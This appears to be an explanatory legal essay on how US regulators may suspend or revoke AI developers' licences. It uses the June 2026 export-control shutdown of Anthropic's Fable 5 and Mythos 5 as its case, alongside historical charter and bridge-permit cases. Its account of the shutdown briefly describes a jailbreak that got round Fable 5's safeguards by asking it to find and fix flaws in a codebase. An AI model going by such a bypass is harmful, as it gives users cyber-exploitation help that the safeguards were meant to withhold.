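# Procedural limits on regulators' power to suspend or revoke AI developers' licences

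## What it means to take away an AI developer's licence, and the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license doctors, banks, broadcasters and nuclear reactors, and can withdraw those licences. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and some company executives in the United States have discussed licensing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The power to withdraw a licence would give such a scheme most of its force, but it is also the part most open to abuse, because an official could use it against a company that is unpopular rather than dangerous.

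Procedural limits are the rules on how officials may suspend or revoke a licence. They determine which reasons count, how much warning the company gets, whether it has a right to be heard, and which court can overturn the decision. No US statute yet requires a frontier developer to hold a licence, so most of these rules do not exist for AI. The one real case to learn from began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made a licence compulsory, by letter and with immediate effect, for two models of the AI company Anthropic. The company switched both off for every customer that evening, and one of them stayed off for nineteen days.

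### Licences and the ways of losing one

US law defines a licence very broadly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that sets ground rules for federal agencies, a licence includes all or part of any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission. If an agency approves the launch of a model, or exempts one model from a general ban, the developer therefore probably holds a licence, even if nobody calls it one.

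An agency can end or narrow such a permission in several ways. Revocation ends it permanently, so the holder must apply again to resume. Suspension stops the activity temporarily, but the licence still exists and the holder can resume when the suspension ends. Restriction leaves the licence in force but excludes some customers or uses, or adds a condition. Non-renewal applies only to licences with an expiry date, and the agency only has to decline to issue the next one.

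For an AI developer, the difference between suspension and revocation is smaller than it looks. A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so its owner can survive six idle months. A frontier model may be ahead of its rivals for only about that long, so by the time a six-month suspension ends, the developer may have a licence to sell an outdated model.

An agency is a part of the executive government, such as the Commerce Department or one of its bureaus, that has only the powers Congress has given it by statute. The first legal question about any agency order is therefore which statute authorizes it. Due process is the constitutional rule that officials must use fair procedure before they deprive a person of life, liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment applies this rule to the federal government. Companies count as persons for this purpose, and a licence can count as property. Judicial review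 is a court's examination of what an agency has done. The judge normally asks whether the agency had the power to act, followed the proper steps and had adequate reasons, rather than deciding the matter afresh. The judge can set the order aside or forbid officials to enforce it.

### From licensing proposals to a "voluntary" framework

Proposals to license frontier AI predate the 2026 dispute. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable systems and have the power to revoke those licences. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that included licensing for advanced models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes three things a licence could cover: the computing cluster, the training run, or the release of the finished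 model. One licence could cover all three stages, or the owner of the data centre and the developer could each need their own.

Smith wrote almost entirely about how a company would earn a licence and hardly at all about how it would lose one, but the effect of revocation depends heavily on whether the licence covers training or release. Revoking a training licence stops the developer from making its next model without affecting existing customers, whereas revoking a release licence cuts customers off from the product the same day.

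Congress enacted none of this. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs federal agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. That work was to include a voluntary framework under which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, would use classified benchmarking to decide which models the framework covers.

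Trump included a clause in the same order stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The clause limits only how agencies may interpret that section. It does not affect any licensing powers they already hold under statutes, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

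Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Two bills pending in Congress would create powers to stop a model: the FRONTIER Act, which provides for emergency orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act. Until one of them passes, a US official who wants to stop a model has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose.

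### The shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that government officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

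Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards). According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

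Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. It also cites a source at Anthropic who said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further detail. Herrera and Nolan attribute the deadline to the Commerce Department, and their source on Anthropic's side said the government had given no earlier sign of concern. Some later accounts, including the Atlantic Council's, treat the 90 minutes as the time to comply with the written order. But on the Axios timeline the deadline passed at 2.30 p.m., before the written order arrived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts its arrival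 at 5.21 p.m.

In that letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from the department. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported the terms from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

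The order allowed US citizens to go on using both models, but it took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce demanded a licence for something that had needed none that morning. This was not formally a revocation, because Anthropic held no licence, but its commercial effect was a suspension without notice. In one respect Anthropic was worse off than the holder of a suspended licence, because it had no existing permission to return to and would have had to apply for one.

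### Two accounts of why it happened

Officials presented the order as a response to a refusal by Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to act and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Sacks described the jailbreak as giving users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

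Anthropic replied that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Two weeks later the company published tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw in one case, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and saw Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask.

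The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but they are specific and give strong evidence that this bypass gave nobody anything new. Officials were worried more broadly that a model with exceptional hacking ability was on open sale and that its safeguards had failed in at least one place within days. Anthropic does not dispute the ability, and describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models raised no such concern because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, showing that weaker models can do the same thing does little to answer the concern.

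Anthropic's better answer is that if any jailbreak were enough for a recall, no frontier model could stay on sale, because the company suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The accounts contradict each other on one question of fact. Either officials explained the problem to Anthropic and it refused to deal with it, or officials demanded a shutdown without explaining the problem. Even an hour-long hearing, with a record, would have settled which account was true.

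Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the court dispute.

Lutnick's letter gave a different reason from either of these: an unacceptable risk that the models would be diverted to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. As Gizmodo pointed out, the letter contained nothing about cybersecurity. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports yet another reason, from an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not speed up the hardening of federal networks, though it could repair a jailbreak.

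### Whether using a model is an export

The written reason came from the export-control power that Lutnick used. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of civilian goods and technology with military uses. The regulations let the Bureau privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, with no public rulemaking first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly, chiefly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No earlier letter had been as broad as this one.

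Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before.

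The first provision concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models served. The harder problem, which affects both provisions, is that Commerce can license exports, and it is not obvious that anyone had exported anything.

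Under the Regulations, sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. For example, a company that shows controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in California has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. A user of Fable 5, however, never receives the model. Its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, stay on the servers, and the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

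Most of the Bureau's own record points against treating remote access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the Bureau did not already have that power.

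Commerce could reply in two ways. The first is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so access could gradually release the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule, although a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of that laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make chat access one.

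The second reply is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observed that the Regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory avoids the question of release, since the user receives the answer. But it fits Lutnick's letter badly, because Lutnick put the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help anyone build.

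Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had seen the text, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". The legal basis looks strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees with access to the model weights, a small group that nobody was worried about, and weakest for ordinary foreign customers, the order's main target.

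Commerce also skipped the usual consultation. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but nobody outside Commerce had to sign off on this letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none for "is informed" letters. Kessler also denied that the order rested on a phone call, and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. His answer on consultation is stronger for the first of Lutnick's provisions than for the second. In a letter of 18 June, four House members had argued that section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce controls an emerging technology.

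### Getting the models back

The first court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, which sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Such arguments matter more here because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. That leaves challengers to argue that the department had no such power at all or that it violated the Constitution.

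Legion dropped its suit once access was restored, as its own lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether use counts as export. That question is as unsettled as it was in June, and Commerce remains free to send the same letter again.

Meanwhile, Anthropic negotiated, and its engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

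The same day, OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of launching it openly as planned. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release. Commerce sent no letter and cited no provision in this case, so there was nothing for a court to review. Kessler indicated why a request might be enough when he told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

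Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Accounts that give eighteen days count to the lifting of the controls. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the lawyers who had acted for Legion, lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in return: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

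Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding work more often than before. By its account, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised government testers early access to future frontier models, advance copies of its threat reports, and a share of its computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work. Congress had not required any of it of AI developers, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while negotiating with its main product switched off.

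In the last paragraph of the 30 June letter, Lutnick also reserved Commerce's right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lawyers call this a reserved power, meaning that the state keeps the right to change or end what it has granted. The first condition barely limits that power, and the second depends on commitments whose full terms nobody has published. Lutnick did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal before using it.

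### Reason, hearing and timing

The four House members, two from each party, had put most of the right questions to Lutnick while the models were still off. In their letter, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they first asked why Commerce had acted, including what facts supported the finding about foreign military intelligence and whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models. A company can answer a charge only if it knows what the charge is, and in June Anthropic was negotiating over a jailbreak even though the written charge concerned foreign military intelligence.

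They next asked what hearing Anthropic had received before the order, in particular whether it had seen the factual basis and had a chance to fix the problem. Officials can argue that hours of telephone calls gave Anthropic that chance, and Anthropic can reply that they did not, because the callers would not describe the threat. No rule specified how much explanation or time would have been enough.

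The last question is whether a developer should have the chance to answer before or after the order takes effect. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic argued its case by telephone on the Friday, before it switched the models off, but failed to persuade officials that the jailbreak was simple and unnecessary given what other models could do. The joint review of Amazon's report and the evidence took place over the following two weeks, while both models were offline. If the jailbreak was as grave as Sacks believed, it was right to act before the review, since a model that provides cyber weapons should not stay on sale during a legal dispute. But if Anthropic's tests are right, customers across the world lost the product for nineteen days over something that eight other models could already do.

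## Deciding whether to allow revocation at will: corporate charters

Lutnick's reserved right to bring back the licence requirement resembles a clause that American states have put into company charters since at least 1822. In the early nineteenth century, investors who wanted to form a bank or a railroad usually asked the state legislature for a charter, a statute that created their company and set out its powers. Some of those powers were unusual, such as issuing banknotes or laying track in a public street. Legislators sometimes wanted to end a charter they regretted, while investors who had spent money relying on it wanted to keep it. The outcome depended mostly on how a few words were drafted, and anyone who writes a revocation clause for AI has to choose among much the same words.

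### Dartmouth College and the reserved power

The British Crown granted Dartmouth College its charter in 1769. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature renamed the college a university, raised the number of trustees from twelve to twenty-one, had the governor and council choose the nine new ones, and added a board of overseers that could veto important decisions. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a minority of the old trustees could now join the new ones and remove the majority.

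The old trustees sued, and in 1819 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. Donors had given money to the college relying on its charter, and Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that this exchange had "every ingredient of a complete and legitimate contract". The Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts, so New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter without the trustees' consent. The same reasoning covered businesses, so legislators who had assumed they could amend or repeal a charter like any other statute no longer had that power.

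Story described how states could keep the power to revoke charters. He endorsed an 1806 Massachusetts decision, *Wales v. Stetson*, in which the judges had said that no later statute could destroy a corporation's vested rights unless the legislature had reserved a power to do so in the act of incorporation. Justice Samuel Miller, in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1881), had no doubt that Story meant to help states keep most of their old control. A state does not break a contract by using a term that lets it end the contract.

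New York reserved the power to revoke in a charter of 1822, and New Jersey did the same in a bank charter of 1824. In 1831 Massachusetts made every later charter subject to "amendment, alteration, or repeal at the pleasure of the legislature". South Carolina passed a similar law in 1841, which the Supreme Court considered in *Tomlinson v. Jessup* (1872), but it let the legislature expressly exempt a company. Wisconsin put the power in its constitution, as the Supreme Court noted in *Stone v. Wisconsin* (1876). Pennsylvania's constitution let the legislature revoke a charter only in such a way "that no injustice be done to the corporators", a clause that the U.S. Supreme Court considered in a dispute over Philadelphia streetcar fees. Pennsylvania's judges held in *Commonwealth v. Fayette County Railroad* (1867) that the power was equally valid in a constitution, a general law or a single charter.

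Investors could lose a great deal under such a clause. The New Jersey bank paid the state $25,000 for its charter, and the legislature repealed the charter in less than a year. New York's chancellor rejected the argument, made in court, that a power to destroy a grant contradicts the grant. He answered that the reservation was "only a limitation of the grant", and Justice Marcus Morton quoted him in *Crease v. Babcock* (1839). Even so, people in Massachusetts were still forming companies under charters terminable at pleasure thirty-six years after the 1831 law, though this does not show what extra return they wanted for the risk.

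### What a legislature could take

One of those later companies was the Marginal Freight Railway Company, which received a charter in 1867 to run freight cars through the streets of Boston. In 1872 the legislature repealed the charter and, in the same act, created the Union Freight Railroad Company, with authority to take over the Marginal's tracks. The Marginal's directors refused to sue, so a stockholder named Greenwood did. His lawyers argued that the legislature had simply moved a business from one set of owners to another.

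Miller upheld the repeal. He wrote that because Massachusetts had kept the power to repeal at pleasure, its legislators "need give no reason", and judges could not ask whether they had acted unjustly. So a legislature with this power could favour a competitor, and the investors could protect themselves only through politics.

Miller separated what the company could do only because it had a charter from what any private person could do or own. The repeal ended only the first kind of right, so the Marginal could no longer run cars in the streets or leave its rails there. A bank in the same position could not make new loans or issue new notes. But the Marginal still owned its horses, harness, stables and rolling stock, and could still collect its debts. Its existing contracts remained enforceable unless they depended on the charter, and the stockholders kept their claim on the assets. The Union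 company could take the rails only if it paid for them, as a railroad had to when it took private land.

Two years before Greenwood lost, the justices considered how far Congress could use a reserved power to change a charter without ending it. The Union Pacific Railroad had built its line with federal land and a loan of about $27 million in government bonds. By 1878 it had about $80 million in secured debt due within twenty years, and it was paying out its earnings as dividends. Congress had kept the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" the charter, and used it to require the company to pay enough into a Treasury fund each year to bring its total payments to the government to a quarter of net earnings.

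In the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879), Chief Justice Morrison Waite of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the requirement. He reasoned that Congress could amend the charter to add any rule for running the company that it could have included originally, but the rule could apply only to the future. Congress could not take back the land, cancel existing mortgages or seize property the company had acquired. Waite also repeated a warning from an earlier case that alterations must be reasonable and made in good faith, and that a legislature could not impose "sheer oppression and wrong" by calling it an amendment. On this reasoning, a regulator with a reserved power could require new safety tests before a licensed AI developer's next sale, but could not take what the developer had earned from past sales.

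Miller let a legislature end a charter for no reason, although Waite required good faith when it changed one. An official who may revoke a licence for no reason can therefore threaten revocation to obtain a condition that a court would strike down if the official ordered it. Justice Stephen Field raised a related concern in his dissent in *Union Pacific Railroad v. United States*, one of the cases that Waite decided. He objected that the ruling let the government decide its own claim to the company's earnings without any judicial inquiry.

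Congress itself was more cautious about outright punishment, even though its power to repeal was unrestricted. The same 1878 act provided that a company that failed to perform its duties for six months would forfeit its federal rights and franchises, but it required the Attorney General to have the forfeiture "judicially enforced", which put the accusation of fault before a judge.

A state that had reserved no power over a charter could still act to protect public health or morals. In 1867 Mississippi's legislature chartered a lottery company for twenty-five years, in return for $5,000 up front, $1,000 a year and half a percent of receipts. The voters then ratified a constitution that banned lotteries, and the state sued to close the company, while admitting that it had obeyed its charter. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the state in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). Waite wrote that no legislature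 can bargain away the public health or the public morals, so the company had "nothing more than a license", which the state could withdraw even if the company had paid for it.

The question had been open until then. Oxford University Press's *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick* reports that a federal judge had recently ruled that Louisiana could not repeal its own lottery's charter, even if most people had come to think the business immoral.

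Waite's language would cover almost any dangerous product, and a government could use it to defend a ban on a class of AI models even after promising developers a fixed term. But the facts of his case were narrower, because Mississippi had closed every lottery in the state. Revocation usually singles out one company, which creates a risk of favouritism.

### Charters that the state could end only for misuse

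Some investors got better terms, with charters that allowed repeal only if the company had misused its privileges or committed some other fault. That gave them a reason to behave well and some protection if they did, but it raised the question of who decided whether the company had misbehaved.

The Chelsea Bank in Massachusetts was chartered from April 1836 to October 1851. Under the 1831 law, the legislature could end a fixed-term charter early only for "some violation of its charter or other default". The legislature repealed the bank's charter in April 1837. A creditor holding two unpaid $1,000 notes then sued the stockholders, who were personally liable for the bank's notes once the charter expired. The stockholders argued that the charter had not expired, because only a judge, not the legislature, had the power to find a default.

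Morton ruled against them. He reasoned that the legislators had not tried anyone, because they had imposed no fine and passed no judgment. They had only investigated the facts, as they do before most legislation. He also read "other default" broadly, to include conduct that broke no rule in the charter but defeated the purpose of the corporation. Courts had to presume that the legislature's finding was correct, and Morton declined to say whether a company could ever prove it wrong. This reading left the investors with little extra protection. Massachusetts had dropped the restriction by 1860.

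Morton then had to decide when the stockholders' liability began. State law kept a dissolved corporation alive for three years to collect its debts and pay its creditors, and the stockholders argued that they owed nothing until those three years had passed. He held that liability attached on the day of repeal. Otherwise the owners of an insolvent bank could sell their shares to people with no money and leave the noteholders unpaid. An AI licensing statute needs a similar rule, because a developer that loses its licence may still owe compensation for harm its model has already done.

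In *Erie & North-East Railroad v. Casey* (1856), Pennsylvania's judges considered an 1842 charter that let the legislature take back a railroad's privileges if the company should "abuse or misuse" them. The company ended its line about 300 metres south of the borough boundary it was supposed to reach, and blocked streets that the charter required it to leave clear. The state sued, and in 1854 the court ordered the company to move its track, but the company only partly complied. In October 1855 the legislature repealed the charter anyway and authorised the governor to put someone in charge of the railroad. The governor chose Joseph Casey, and the company asked the court to stop Casey.

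The company's lawyers argued that the legislature could repeal the charter only if there had been misuse, and that only a court could find misuse, after a trial. Casey's lawyers replied that courts could already forfeit any charter for misuse, whether or not the charter mentioned it, through a proceeding called quo warranto, in which the state demands proof of someone's right to exercise a power. If the legislature had to wait for a court's verdict, the clause would add nothing. Justice Jeremiah Black agreed in his first opinion, in January 1856, writing that "the power to kill what is already dead is no power at all."

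Casey's side went further and argued that the repeal was conclusive proof of misuse, as courts in Iowa and New York had held. Black doubted this in his final opinion that July. A legislature acts without formal notice, a specific accusation or an opportunity for the accused to answer, so he thought its finding did not deserve the respect owed to a court's judgment. He was inclined to give the company a chance afterwards to show the true facts, though he said he spoke for no other judge on that point. The court did hold that the repeal would stand unless the company proved, by plain and satisfactory evidence, that it had not misused its privileges.

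The company could not prove it, and Black's treatment of its excuses depended heavily on the meaning of "abuse". He defined abuse as a positive act, done wilfully by the company's managers, that violated the charter and a public right. Omissions did not count, nor did injuries only to private interests or a conductor's decision to overcharge a passenger. A genuine mistake of fact was an excuse, but a mistake about what the charter required was not. If it were, Black wrote, companies would benefit from ignorance and would sometimes feign it.

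This test was fairly demanding, but Black left a company that failed it with almost no protection. After one proven abuse, the legislature could end the charter whenever it liked. It did not matter that the company had moved its track under a court order, because the clause contained no right to cure. Nor did it matter that the state had already sued over the same conduct and won. An AI licence that copied the 1842 clause would be revocable only for cause until the developer's first serious breach, and revocable at will from then on.

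The railroad got its charter back much as Anthropic got Fable 5 back. In April 1856 the legislature offered to restore the charter on new conditions and told the governor to keep the railroad until the stockholders accepted. They accepted in May, while their lawsuit was still pending. Black gave their acceptance as a further reason to dismiss the suit, since the company had agreed to replace the charter it was suing to recover. A developer that signs new commitments to end a shutdown may likewise weaken its challenge to the shutdown.

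Nine years later a federal court read nearly identical words more favourably to the company. Pennsylvania had taken part of one railroad's route and given it to another company, and the city of Baltimore, which had lent the first company money, sued. In *Baltimore v. Pittsburgh & C. R. Co.* (1865), Justice Robert Grier distinguished three ways of reserving the power. A legislature that keeps an unconditional right may use it arbitrarily. If the charter allows repeal whenever, in the legislature's opinion, the company has misused its privileges, the legislature decides whether it has. But if the charter allows repeal only if the company has misused its privileges, a company that denies the misuse has a right to a hearing, and to have the question tried, before it gives up its property.

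Grier did not trust the legislature to find facts, writing that lobbyists would supply "any necessary falsehood" to careless legislators for a fee. He thought the legislature should instead direct the attorney general to prove misuse in court. The pleadings in his case admitted that the company had done nothing wrong, so he did not need to settle how a disputed accusation should be tried, and his remarks on that carry less weight than Black's ruling. But his distinction between a fact and an official's opinion of a fact is still useful. A court has much less to review when the condition for revocation is that "the Secretary determines that the developer has violated its safety plan" than when it is that "the developer has violated its safety plan".

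### Forfeiture through a court today

Modern law mostly follows the course Grier recommended. Section 284 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest US companies, allows the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. The state's attorney general has to bring the case and prove it. Delaware has also kept the older power in section 394, which lets its legislature amend or repeal the whole corporation statute at pleasure. The state can therefore change the rules for all companies without giving a reason, but it has to persuade a judge to end one company for misconduct.

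Congress uses a similar arrangement for national banks, which get their charters from a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency. Under section 93 of title 12 of the US Code, a bank forfeits its charter if its directors knowingly violate the national banking laws or knowingly let their staff do so. The Comptroller must sue, and a federal court must find the violation, before the bank can be declared dissolved. In 1992 Congress added a route that requires no prior civil suit. After a bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller gives notice and holds a hearing, and must consider whether senior managers knew of the crime, whether the bank co-operated, whether it has since improved its controls, and whether the local community would lose banking services. Closing an insolvent bank is a separate and much faster process.

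Courts are reluctant to dissolve a corporation even when the accusations are serious. In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in the state, alleging that its executives had spent millions of dollars of its money on themselves. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen, a trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the dissolution claims and let the rest of the case continue. He reasoned that the alleged wrongs, if true, had mainly hurt the association and its members and donors rather than the public, and that the attorney general had less drastic remedies. He was also concerned that dissolution could affect the members' freedom of speech and assembly. Black had made much the same distinction between public and private injury in 1856.

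James still won substantial relief against the association's former leader, Wayne LaPierre. In 2024 a jury found him liable for millions of dollars, and Cohen later barred him from paid work at the association for ten years. A statute that lets a regulator fine a company, remove its managers or appoint a monitor gives a judge alternatives to closure, and makes it harder for the regulator to argue that closure is necessary.

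### How far an AI licence resembles a charter

The old cases are a weaker precedent for an agency than they look. Morton and Black, out of respect for the legislature, presumed that a repeal was justified. Its members had voted in public on a statute that named the company. Nobody voted on Lutnick's letter of 12 June, and courts need not presume that a cabinet secretary's factual findings are correct merely because he made them.

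The constitutional protection also differs, because the Contract Clause, which saved Dartmouth College's charter, binds only the states. Waite held that the federal government is still bound by its own contracts and cannot take property without due process of law, but the holder of a federal AI licence would first have to show that it had a contract or a property right. That would be hard if Congress had reserved the power to revoke at will. A developer would have a much better case if its licence ran for a fixed term and could be revoked only for stated faults, as the holder of a fixed-term charter did.

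An AI licence is in one way a lesser privilege than a corporate charter, but losing it could be just as complete a loss in practice. A nineteenth-century bank that lost its charter ceased to exist, except to wind up its affairs, whereas an AI developer that lost its licence would still be a corporation and could sell other things. On Miller's test, the developer would keep its model weights, chips and cash, and would lose only the right to do what required a licence. If the licence covered release, the weights would be nearly useless to the developer, and its contracts to supply customers with the model would end too. The Marginal's owners at least had a buyer for their rails, because the state wanted another company to use them. A government that takes a model off the market for safety reasons does not want anyone to use it, so the developer could expect no such payment.

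## Deciding whether to allow revocation at will: permits for bridges, dams and reactors

The Boston freight company that lost its charter in 1872 could still sell its horses, but a company that loses the right to run a bridge or a dam has much less to sell, because the structure cannot move and has no other use. Congress has had to decide several times how firmly to commit itself to people who invest large sums in such structures. For bridges, it kept the power to change its decision and made the owners bear the cost. For dams, it began the same way and then gave up most of that power. For reactors, it chose an arrangement between these two, which is the closest of the three to what an AI licensing statute would need.

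### The bridge at Cincinnati

In 1868 Ohio and Kentucky chartered a company to bridge the Ohio River between Cincinnati and Newport. Because Congress controls navigable rivers as part of its power over interstate commerce, the company also needed federal consent. Congress gave it in March 1869, on condition that the main span be at least 400 feet long. Congress also reserved the right to withdraw consent, or to order changes, if the bridge ever "substantially and materially obstructed" navigation.

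The company started work on a low bridge with a section that pivoted open for tall boats. In 1870 Congress had three engineers examine every bridge over the Ohio, finished or not. In March 1871 Congress barred the company from continuing unless the main span cleared low water by 100 feet, which was high enough to need no opening section. The company redesigned the bridge, finished it and sued the government for the extra cost, which Justice Miller put at more than $200,000. Congress had authorised the suit in the 1871 act and told the Treasury to pay if the company won.

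The company lost in *Newport and Cincinnati Bridge Co. v. United States* (1882). Chief Justice Waite wrote for the Supreme Court that Congress had granted a franchise "expressly made defeasible at will", meaning that Congress could end it when it chose. Congress could not have seized the company's property for itself, but when the company spent its money, it accepted the risk that Congress would withdraw its consent and make that property less valuable.

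"At will" was a loose description of the clause, which mentioned obstruction. The company argued that Congress could act only after a court had found that the bridge actually obstructed the river. Waite replied that a court could decide whether the company had kept to the terms of its permission, but only Congress could decide whether those terms protected navigation well enough. The same distinction applies to AI. A judge can decide as a question of fact whether a developer followed its safety plan, but whether the plan is good enough for the capabilities the model turns out to have is a judgment about risk. The dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about that judgment, since the order did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule.

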